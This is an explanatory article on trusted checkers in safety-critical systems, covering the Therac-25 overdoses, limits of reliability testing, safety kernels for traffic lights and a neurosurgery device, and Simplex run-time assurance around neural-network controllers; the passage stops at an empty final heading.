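# Trusted checkers and advisory channels in safety-critical systems

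## What is an asymmetric safety architecture?

An asymmetric safety architecture is a design in which one component, the primary, does a system's main work and a second, usually much simpler component guards against the primary's failures. The second component is called the checker, or sometimes the guard, and it judges whether the primary's output or behaviour is acceptable. Both are channels, a general term for components that can help keep the system safe. Nuclear plants, aircraft, cars, medical machines and robots all use such designs.

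The Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, illustrate the idea. Both were radiation therapy machines that treated tumours with a beam of electrons or with X-rays made from that beam, and each was run by a small computer. The Therac-20 also had protective circuits, independent of the computer, that monitored how the machine spread its electron beam and kept the beam off if something was wrong. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left most of that work to software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses from the Therac-25 between June 1985 and January 1987.

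Two of the six happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and came from a bug in the code that handled the operator's typing. Setting the machine's magnets took about eight seconds. If the operator corrected the treatment mode from X-rays to electrons within that time, the turntable that carried the beam-spreading equipment moved to its electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. X-ray treatment needs roughly 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. One patient, whose prescription was 180 rads, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second and died five months later. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then found the same bug in a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Whenever a new class of students practised on the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, which he traced to unusual ways of editing the settings.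 Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In the Therac machines, the fault was a flaw in the code that lay dormant as long as operators typed slowly. A quick correction activated it and produced an error, the mismatch between turntable and beam settings. The software failed when it went on to command the beam. On the Therac-20, this failure ended in a safe state, a condition in which the system can do no harm, because the machine sat idle with its beam off. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly distinguishes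 a train that fails safely by halting from one that crashes.

A demand is an occasion when the system must respond correctly to stay safe, such as a press of the key that starts the beam. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a component fails on a demand drawn at random from real operation. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) counts the program's internal state as part of the demand, along with its inputs. A 1987 overdose at Yakima, Washington, shows why. The Therac-25 software kept a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a setup routine, and the software skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, and the same keypress a fraction of a second later would have been harmless.

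With a primary and a checker, each demand has four possible outcomes. The primary may work correctly with no alarm from the checker, or it may fail and the checker may detect the failure. The other two outcomes are errors by the checker, which can miss a failure or raise a false alarm about a correct output. People do not always know which outcome has occurred. The blown fuses in Chicago had been a nuisance ever since the centre acquired the machine, but they were correct detections of a dangerous fault.

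### Versions that vote and components that check

The best-studied way of tolerating faults in software is symmetric. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a decider compares their results and usually takes the majority. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat et al., 1990) compares a three-version system with a recovery block, in which a primary program runs first and an acceptance test examines its result. If the test rejects that result, a secondary program runs and the test examines its result too. Although it contains a spare program, the recovery block is asymmetric because one part produces results and another judges them. In the simpler of the paper's models, a recovery block is more reliable than a single program provided, roughly, that the test fails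 less often than the primary. Arlat and colleagues expected this to hold in practice because the test is usually simpler than the primary.

Symmetric designs are expensive and fairly rare. Asymmetric ones are widespread, ranging from a single line of code that checks a value to a separate application that monitors a whole system. Popov and Strigini observe that N-version programming, a symmetric design, has been "hugely controversial", with critics questioning both its effectiveness and its cost, while software engineers treat checkers as good practice and often do not mention that they are a form of fault tolerance.

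Popov and Strigini attribute this to a belief in simplicity. A checker only has to verify a result, which is often easier than computing it. If a program calculates sines, for example, any result above 1 is wrong whatever the input, and very little code can catch it. The checker's programmers also seem likely to make different mistakes from the primary's, because the two tasks differ so much. They accept these arguments as reasons to build checkers, but not as a measure of safety. Experiments and theory both showed that an equally plausible belief, once held by many people, was unfounded, namely that separately written versions would fail independently of one another. When Popov and Strigini applied the same kind of probabilistic model to a primary and its checker, they likewise found that an assessor cannot infer how good the pair is from how good each component is.

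A checker can also introduce its own hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger from fire but requires designers to consider what happens if it malfunctions. So the lack of controversy about checkers is weak evidence that they work, since it may only reflect how cheap and familiar they are.

### Why designers concentrate their evidence in a small part

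For the most critical systems, it is impossible to test the primary enough to make a checker unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby give the arithmetic for commercial aircraft. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. An aircraft type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the critical failure rate can be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours.

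If a system runs for *n* hours of testing without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50–50. (If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of surviving a further *m* hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*.) Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require about a billion hours of testing, which is around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the first failure among 10,000 copies on test would take 114 years to appear on average, and according to the paper, budgets for such systems rarely cover more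 than ten copies.

The Therac-25 fell far short of this. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours had been free of failures, they would have supported only a 50% chance of no failure in the next 2,700. AECL's 1983 safety analysis nevertheless assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong beam energy. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis did not justify this figure and excluded programming errors.

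Systems that act only on demand, such as the equipment that shuts down a reactor, have the same problem. To be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below one in a thousand, testers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure, and a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, which by the same calculation would take about 46 million demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the requirement for a later design, the UK EPR, is 10⁻⁹. They avoid naming a fixed limit to what testing can establish. Cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment correctly tells a success from a failure.

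Voting among several versions of a program does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the voting system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they do not, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. To show that two versions almost never fail together, testers would need the same impossible number of hours they were trying to avoid.

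The remaining evidence comes from the design itself. If engineers understand how a component works and have examined how it was made, they can have some confidence that it contains no relevant faults, and a feasible amount of testing can then support a much stronger claim about its reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of somebody who is already 95% confident that a system is free of faults. For that person, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. If a new system will accumulate 10⁵ hours of operation in its first year, 10⁴ hours of testing can support its introduction, and each year of failure-free service can support the next. The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the approach exposes the earliest users to somewhat more risk than later ones.

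This kind of evidence is hard to get for complicated systems, since complexity both causes faults and hides them. Designers therefore try to separate the parts that deal with hazards from the parts that deliver the system's ordinary functions, and to keep the first group as small and simple as they can. AECL took this approach only after the Therac-25 accidents. It hired an outside consultant to inspect the machine's most dangerous functions. For two of them, spreading the beam and choosing its energy, the consultant found no faulty path through the code but could not reach high confidence, because the code was complex and time was short. AECL then fitted both functions with interlocks independent of the computer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same approach for machine learning components. These components get their behaviour from training, and engineers do not understand their inner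 workings well enough to support a strong claim about them.

### Trust and authority

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. In this field, a component is trusted when the system's safety argument relies on it because of evidence about its design, though it can still fail. Authority is the power to change what the system does without another component's approval. A carefully verified alarm can be trusted without having any authority. The Therac-25 software had almost complete authority over the radiation beam, with very little evidence to justify it. An asymmetric design usually lets an untrusted primary component control ordinary operation and gives a trusted checker the power to overrule it when safety is at stake.

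Authority may also run in one direction only. The protective circuits of the Therac-20 could keep the beam off and had no means of turning it on, so the worst result of a false alarm was a delayed treatment. Designs differ a good deal in how much authority each channel has:

| Arrangement | Who may act | When the two channels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel alone (one-out-of-two, or 1oo2) | Each channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself | The system goes to the safe state, whichever channel called for it |
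| Veto | The checker can block the primary's commands but gives none of its own | The blocked command has no effect |
| Takeover | The checker can put its own commands, or those of a backup, in place of the primary's | The checker or the backup controls the system |
| Advice only | The advisory channel can warn but cannot act | The primary's action stands unless a person or another component decides to change it |

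A reactor with two separate shutdown channels is the usual example of the first arrangement. If one channel misses a failure, the other can still stop the plant, but a false alarm from either will also stop it. The Therac-20's circuits are an example of a veto. A safety kernel is a strict form of veto, a small trusted component through which every safety-relevant command must pass. Takeover suits systems that cannot simply stop. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that flies under the control of machine learning and counts as safe while it stays inside a set volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over the steering if the aircraft leaves that volume.

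Advice can be hard to tell from authority in a real machine. When the Therac-25 detected certain problems, it paused the treatment and displayed a message. The operator could resume by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The software had the authority to interrupt the beam, but the operator decided whether it stayed off. Such messages were common and almost always harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the display showed "no dose" after each pause, and the operator pressed "P" four times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

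The Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL that November to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that a single keypress could no longer restart it. AECL instead cut the permitted number of retries from five to three. In the first Tyler accident, four months later, the operator again pressed "P" after the first overdose and the machine fired again. The final correction plan, in July 1987, required a full reset after every interruption from the dose-measuring system. AECL also added a hardware circuit that halts the beam after one pulse of dangerously high radiation, whatever the software or the operator does next.

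## What can a safety kernel guarantee?

The hardware circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 in 1987 enforces a single rule, whatever the software does. Designers of safety kernels want the same assurance for many rules, usually in software. They took the idea from computer security, where people had to run large, unverified programs on machines that also held secret files.

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, a single isolated mechanism that mediates every access to data. Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993) gives three requirements for it: (1) it must enforce the chosen policy correctly and be small and simple enough to analyze and test completely, (2) no program can bypass it, and (3) no program can modify it.

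A security kernel is a stripped-down operating system that meets these requirements on ordinary hardware. Suppose a user with top-secret clearance runs a program that contains hidden code for leaking documents. The program can read top-secret files, but the kernel prevents it from writing to a file with a lower classification, so it cannot simply copy the documents to where other users could read them. Nothing outside the kernel then has to be trusted for security. Rushby adds that kernels were rarely this pure in practice. Designers moved extra functions inside to make the system fast enough, and they left some security-critical programs outside, which they then had to trust separately.

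### Forbidden acts and missing acts

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a kernel could enforce safety as well as secrecy. He concluded that it can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which the system does something forbidden, but not of faults of omission, in which it fails to do something necessary.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's condition in symbols:

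∀α ∈ op* : P(α)

Here *op* is the set of operations that any part of the system can perform, inside or outside the kernel. The star means all finite sequences of these operations, α is any one of those sequences, and P is the safety property. In words, P holds whatever operations the system performs and in whatever order. The sequences include everything a buggy or malicious primary might do, so the proof needs no assumptions about the primary.

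The guarantee does not cover failures to act, because P must hold for every sequence of commands, including those in which the primary crashes and never issues another. If the program crashes, "The X-ray source never switches on within 0.2 seconds of switching off" is still true, but "The reactor shuts down when it overheats" may not be. As Rushby explains in the survey, a kernel influences the software above it only by withholding facilities. If a weapon can fire only through the kernel, the kernel can enforce the order "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot make the aiming accurate.

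Rushby's argument was informal. In 2000, Schneider proved a general version in *Enforceable Security Policies*. He considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps as they happen and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has no information about the future, so it can enforce only rules whose violation happens at an identifiable moment. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, a technical term with no special connection to accidents. The mechanism can't enforce a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, because at every moment the good thing might still happen. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. The mechanism can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

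A rule that nobody may wait longer than ten seconds is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. But the mechanism enforces rules by stopping things, and it cannot stop time, so it cannot enforce this one. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting the program would enforce it. Schneider's analysis also implies that forbidding more never breaks a safety property, so a kernel that refused every command would be perfectly safe in this sense but useless.

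Designers can sometimes turn a dangerous error of omission into one of commission, which a kernel can control. Rushby's survey takes an example from Nancy Leveson, in which a reactor protection program compares plant measurements with their limits and marks the excessive ones as "tripped". If the program starts with every measurement untripped and stalls halfway, it may never mark the dangerous one. If it starts with every measurement tripped and clears each one only after checking it, a stall leads to an unnecessary shutdown. The program can then miss a dangerous measurement only by wrongly clearing it.

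### What the guarantee depends on

Every safety-relevant command has to pass through the kernel. This is harder to establish in a large system than to show in a diagram. Schneider discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a certain file. The rule works only if somebody has identified every way of sending a message, including any deep inside the system.

The rest of the software must also be unable to alter the kernel's code or data. If a faulty program could overwrite the kernel's record of when a traffic light last changed, the kernel would apply a correct rule to false information.

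Next, engineers must be able to state the property in terms of things the kernel controls. Ammann points out that a kernel cannot by itself guarantee a property that refers to a variable outside its control. For example, a kernel can guarantee that it never issues two conflicting green signals, but not that two conflicting green lamps are never lit at once, because that also depends on the wiring.

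Finally, the kernel must be simple enough to verify, and the usual kind of verification is not sufficient. Rushby notes that engineers normally prove that each layer of a system does everything the layer above needs. Such a proof does not rule out extra behaviour, such as copying files to the wrong place. Because extra behaviour is the danger in a kernel, he concludes that engineers must verify its absence directly on the implementation.

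A safety kernel runs on hardware that can fail. Rushby describes a weapon that required many independent secret codes before release. Its analysts concluded from this that the chance of an accidental release was below 2⁻⁴²⁹. But because of how the program compared the codes, a single stuck bit in the processor would have made every comparison succeed, whatever codes arrived.

### A kernel for traffic lights

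Ammann worked the idea through in full for a traffic-light controller. The basic rules of a traffic light are simple, but its controller has to deal with vehicle sensors, network messages, commands from a front panel and emergency vehicles that demand right of way. The source code can exceed 10 megabytes. Ammann's kernel enforces four rules, which he derived from an American industry standard:

- **P1.** In normal operation and in automatic flashing mode, at least one light in every pair of conflicting directions is red.
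- **P2.** In the same modes, a light may leave red only after a set clearance time on every conflicting direction, which gives vehicles time to leave the junction.
- **P3.** In normal operation, a light may leave yellow only after a set time.
- **P4.** After an error, the lights must stay in a special flashing mode for a minimum period.

To apply these rules, the kernel stores each light's colour and when it last changed, the operating mode, whether there is a current error, and when the last error occurred. The rest of the software can change a light only by calling one of the kernel's operations, each of which has preconditions. For example, the kernel turns a light green only if it is red, all conflicting lights are red, and the clearance time has passed for each of them.

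Suppose a traffic engineer has given the east–west direction a yellow time of 4 seconds and a clearance time of 2 seconds. East–west is green and north–south has been red for a while. A hasty program might produce this sequence:

| Time | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | East–west to yellow | Permitted | The light is green |
| 3 s | East–west to red | Refused | Yellow for only 3 of the 4 seconds |
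| 4 s | East–west to red | Permitted | Yellow for 4 seconds |
| 5 s | North–south to green | Refused | East–west red for only 1 of the 2 seconds |
| 6 s | North–south to green | Permitted | East–west red for 2 seconds |

The proof that the kernel enforces its rules is short. For P2, Ammann considers the last operation in an arbitrary sequence. Only two operations can change a light from red to another colour, the one that turns it green and the one that starts automatic flashing. Both check the clearance time first, so no sequence can violate P2, regardless of its length or the program that produced it.

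Real traffic lights already have a separate hardware unit that monitors the controller's output and forces the lights into a safe flashing mode if it detects a conflict. Ammann argues for having both this unit and the kernel. The hardware unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds to every junction, because a longer one would be intolerable at some of them, so it would have accepted the premature green at 5 seconds in the table. The kernel has the figures for the particular junction, and it can block the command before drivers notice and log it as a software fault.

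The kernel cannot prevent a short circuit from lighting two conflicting green lamps, even if all its commands were correct, and it cannot detect the fault from the commands that pass through it. The hardware unit can detect the fault because it monitors the signals themselves. Another part of the system can then report the error to the kernel, which switches to the flashing mode.

Ammann also works through a fault that Leveson and two colleagues had found in a small traffic-light program. The program could switch the north–south light straight from green to red and then turn the east–west light green. His kernel rejects the first request because the north–south light was never yellow, and would then have to reject the second because that light is still green. This prevents conflicting signals, but drivers on the east–west road may be left at a red light that never changes. Three of the four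 rules set minimum waits and none sets a maximum, as one would expect from Schneider's result about deadlines. Ammann counts an interruption of service as a safety concern, so a light stuck on red is not entirely harmless.

The designer deliberately left the standard's minimum green time out of the kernel's rules. A short green is not dangerous, and an approaching ambulance may need one. If the kernel enforced the minimum, it would stop the signal from changing early for the ambulance.

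### A kernel for a neurosurgery machine

John Knight and Kevin Wika at the University of Virginia tried the idea on two larger systems. One was the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental device for brain surgery. It moves a small magnet through the brain to a tumour or other target by varying the currents in six superconducting coils, while X-ray cameras track the magnet. The other was the university's 2-megawatt research reactor. Their paper *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* reports 42 safety policies for the surgical device and, in a preliminary count, 43 for the reactor. For example, the current requested for a coil in the surgical device must lie between −100 and +100 amperes, and the total X-ray dose in one operation must stay below 100 millirem.

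In Knight and Wika's architecture, the kernel controls access to all the devices and enforces its policies whatever the application programs do. Knight and Wika stress that this separates Rushby's proposal from other designs with the same name. Most of those kernels enforce the safety policies only if the application uses their services properly. In Rushby's formula, they guarantee P only for the sequences that a well-behaved program would produce, although a kernel is needed because the program may misbehave.

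Much of the difficulty came from the system around the kernel. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) concluded from their work on the surgical device that a kernel generally has to run alongside a large amount of potentially unreliable software. The device used several networked computers. It also used a good deal of off-the-shelf software that the team did not control, according to Knight, Cass and colleagues in *Testing a Safety-Critical Application*. The X-ray and high-energy equipment was not available for routine testing, and the calculations were so complex that it was hard to tell whether an output was correct.

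The team used reversal checks for this last problem. Finding the coil currents that will produce a desired force is complicated, but the reverse calculation is simple. One of the policies therefore requires the system to calculate the force from the requested currents before it moves the seed, and to confirm that this force would push the seed within 5 degrees of the intended direction.

Knight and Wika sorted their policies into twelve classes. For the prototype kernel, they chose the six most closely tied to the devices, because the devices are what cause accidents. Enforcing the rest would have brought less benefit and made the kernel slower, more expensive and harder to verify. In *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), Wika similarly concluded that a kernel can enforce a significant set of policies, namely those directly related to the operation of devices.

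Knight reports in *Safety Analysis* that the team generated the kernel automatically from a formal specification of the policies, integrated it into the surgical system and found that it performed very well in tests. Wika showed that several techniques for analysing and testing such a kernel are feasible, which is less than a finished proof. Automatic generation also means that engineers have to trust the generator unless they verify the code it produces.

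Many of the policies also go beyond what Rushby claimed for a kernel. If the seed moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, the coil currents must go to zero. If the water in the reactor pool falls below a set level, the control rods must drop in and stop the reactor. The kernel cannot achieve either of these by refusing commands. It has to issue a command itself, so the guarantee now depends on the kernel running in time, on accurate sensors and on devices that respond. Engineers can reasonably rely on these, but they need separate evidence, which a proof over all sequences of commands does not supply.

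### Accidents with a correct kernel

A correct kernel may enforce the wrong policy, a mistake that designers of aircraft monitors have also made. Ammann's example contains a small gap of this kind. In his summary of the safety requirements, a light must be yellow for a while before it turns red, but his rule P3 restricts only changes away from yellow. A light that jumped from green to red would therefore break none of the four rules. His kernel blocks the jump only because the operation that turns a light red has a stricter precondition than the rules require. An engineer could write a different kernel, prove that it satisfies P1 to P4, and still have lights that jump from green to red.

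Mistakes in stating requirements are common in critical software. Rushby cites a study of faults found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the 197 faults with potentially serious effects, 194 were problems in the specifications of functions and interfaces, and only 3 were coding errors. A kernel can still help with specification faults, because it protects against a badly specified primary if its own policy is right, and a list of 42 short policies is much easier to review than the specification of a whole surgical system. But reviewers still have to think of the hazards themselves, because proving the kernel correct does not identify hazards that its policies omit.

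Refusing a command is also safe only where doing nothing is safe. For the Therac-20 it was, because an idle machine harms nobody. In the surgical device, doing nothing is less clearly safe. Suppose the X-ray dose reaches its limit while the magnetic seed is still moving through the patient's brain. A kernel that enforced the dose policy would refuse further X-rays. The vision system could then no longer locate the seed, and another policy requires zero current in the coils when that happens during a movement. Each policy is sensible, but together they could leave the seed stranded in the brain. Whoever writes the policies has to decide whether that is better than a few more millirem, which is a medical question.

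The same difficulty arises in spacecraft. Rushby quotes a rule that the interval between switching on two radio transmitters must be less than 30 seconds or more than 6 minutes. Spacecraft have emergency routines that respond to a fault by preparing the radios to receive commands from Earth. If such a routine needed the second transmitter one minute after the first had come on, a kernel that enforced the rule would delay the recovery by five minutes.

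Rushby considers aircraft flight control the clearest example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service. A kernel could refuse a dangerous command to the elevators, but the aircraft would then keep flying on the previous command, which may soon be just as dangerous. The aircraft needs a correct command in time, and if the primary controller cannot give one, a second controller has to take over.

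## How does a trusted controller take over from an untrusted one?

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor, in another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover, but the unconscious student could not respond to either. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run-time assurance, a general term for methods that override an untrusted controller while the system is operating.

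The classic design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 report. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), was to let people test new and complex controllers safely on critical systems. The primary is a high-performance but unverified controller. A safe controller runs beside it, and is simple enough to verify and may do no more than stop the system. The checker is a trusted decision rule that chooses at every moment which of the two controls the system. In the F-16, the pilot was the primary and the safe controller was a single fixed manoeuvre.

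Simplex can supply a command that the primary controller failed to give, which a safety kernel cannot do. With either design, engineers do not have to verify the primary controller or repeat the proof when someone replaces it, which makes Simplex attractive for machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses Simplex as the run-time layer of a proposed scheme for vehicles and robots with learned components.

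### The states from which recovery is possible

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate the states that are allowed now from the states that are safe. The decision rule needs the second group, which is known as the recoverable set. It contains every state from which the safe controller, if it took over at once, would keep the system within its safety limits from then on. In symbols:

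R = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed, A is the set of allowed states, and φ(t; x) is the state the system reaches after the safe controller runs it for time t from x. The set of recoverable states depends on the safe controller as well as the machine. For example, a safe controller that can steer a car around an obstacle can recover from some states in which a controller that only brakes would crash.

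Before each command from the primary takes effect, the rule predicts the system's state at the next check. The command goes through if that state is in R; otherwise, the safe controller takes over immediately.

To prove that this works, suppose the system starts in R. When the rule accepts a command, it has already checked that the next state is in R. When the rule rejects a command, the safe controller starts from a state in R and, by definition, can keep the system safe from there. The system therefore never leaves R. Like Ammann's proof for traffic lights, this proof needs no assumptions about the primary.

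The switch has to happen before the system leaves the set of states from which the trusted controller is guaranteed to recover it. If the switching rule tested only the present state, it could accept a command at one check that made recovery impossible by the next.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its safe controller only brakes, decelerating the car at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes act and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop.

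The rule runs every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 m if it holds its speed. Suppose it runs when the car is 53, 51 and 49 m from the wall. At 53 m the rule can let the primary continue, because the car will still be able to stop at the next check, at 51 m. At 51 m it must switch, because at 49 m it will be too late. The threshold is therefore 52 m, which is the stopping distance plus the 2 m travelled between checks, and the rule switches at the first check that finds less than that. If the primary might accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the threshold rises to about 53.4 m.

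These figures depend on the road. If it is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping takes 60 m, so a car that begins its emergency stop 52 m from the wall hits it at 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. If the road allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m and hits the wall at nearly 14 m/s. In both cases the decision rule and the safe controller work as designed. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s², which these roads don't allow.

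Designers can protect against this by assuming the lowest friction they expect. With 2.5 m/s² the threshold becomes 92 m, so on a dry road the car would brake 40 m earlier than necessary. Engineers call this conservatism, and it can reduce safety as well as performance. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to decide that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Their requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions.

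### Switching controllers or correcting commands

Instead of replacing the primary's command, a safety filter can alter it as little as possible. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to B_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint i

The primary's command is u_p, and u is the command the machine receives. The conditions B_i limit how quickly the system may approach the edge of its safe set. If u_p satisfies them, the filter leaves it unchanged.

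The car shows the difference between the two methods. Without the brake delay, it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Let the margin h be the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop, v² / 2a, where v is its speed and a is the strongest braking available. A common kind of filter lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size, so that dh/dt ≥ −γh, where the designer chooses γ. For this car, the condition limits the acceleration to a(γh/v − 1). With γ set to 1 per second, a car moving at 20 m/s faces these limits:

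| Distance to wall | Margin | Limit set by the filter | Effect of a switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | Accelerate at no more than 2.5 m/s² | None |
| 60 m | 20 m | Do not accelerate | None |
| 50 m | 10 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | None |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Full braking |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. At each instant it makes the smallest correction that meets the condition, but its total interference over the whole journey may not be the smallest possible. A larger γ would make it act later and more sharply.

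Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tried both methods in simulation. One spacecraft approached another from almost 10 km away under an aggressive primary that ignored the speed limits. Each method came in two versions. One used a formula for the safe set, worked out in advance, and the other simulated the safe controller at every step to see whether it could still recover. All four versions kept the spacecraft within its limits, but their computing times differed a great deal. These are the averages over 100 simulations, as multiples of the fastest:

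| Method | Formula worked out in advance | Recovery simulated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.00 | 11.31 |
| Filter | 3.25 | 13.33 |

Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce, and filters for physical tests and operations where the computer can handle them. A formula is better if engineers can find one, but this becomes hard as the system grows more complicated. It was easy for the docking problem because the thrusters were strong enough to recover from any state within the speed limits. Filters are also harder to program. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a software framework for both methods, built because engineers found them difficult to write by hand.

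Switching can also cause chattering, in which control passes rapidly between the two controllers. In the docking test, the switching version that simulated its recovery chattered. Chattering wears out motors and valves and makes the ride unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters avoid it because their corrections vary smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) counts chattering as a weakness of filters too, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. The smoothness that Hobbs and colleagues describe is a property of the mathematical design, but a real filter also has to cope with noisy measurements.

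Jäger and colleagues raise a more serious problem for filters, which is that the optimisation may have no solution when two constraints conflict or the motors are too weak. For some kinds of machine, engineers also cannot easily bound how long the calculation will take. A switching rule always has a command ready as long as the system is still in the recoverable set. A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safe one more weight as danger approaches, but the commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the blended command can steer straight into the tree.

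All these methods depend on a model of the machine, so a wrong friction estimate would affect the filter in the table as badly as it would the switching rule.

### Simplex around a neural network

In September 2025, Nesti and colleagues reported two working systems in which a neural network was the primary controller. In both, a single chip ran two virtual machines. One ran the neural network under Linux, and the other ran the safe controller and the decision rule and had sole control of the motors. A hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath them, provided the same isolation that a safety kernel needs, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side could not alter the checker.

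The first system balanced a pendulum upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds, and the team approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid in those four dimensions. The rule uses the state to calculate an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1. The rule runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's output is up to date. In a test, someone pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network started to lose control of it, and the safe controller brought it back.

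This rule tests the current state rather than the predicted one, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left the prediction out because computing time was tight (the longest control cycle they measured took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available) and they expected the ellipsoid to be much smaller than the true recoverable set. They also simulated states around the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the safe controller failed. These simulations are good evidence for the pendulum, but the proof no longer applies without the prediction.

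The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long. Its checker used distances from a laser scanner and no learned perception. The team defined three zones around obstacles. The checker limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stopped it in the innermost. Because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, the team set the limits by experiment, driving the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the limits slowed the rover and it finished the course without hitting anything.

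The zones at the sides were smaller than this reasoning would suggest, because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. The team accepted the smaller zones because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. The safety argument at the sides therefore depends partly on the primary controller's behaviour, a dependence that Simplex is meant to avoid.

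### Several safe controllers

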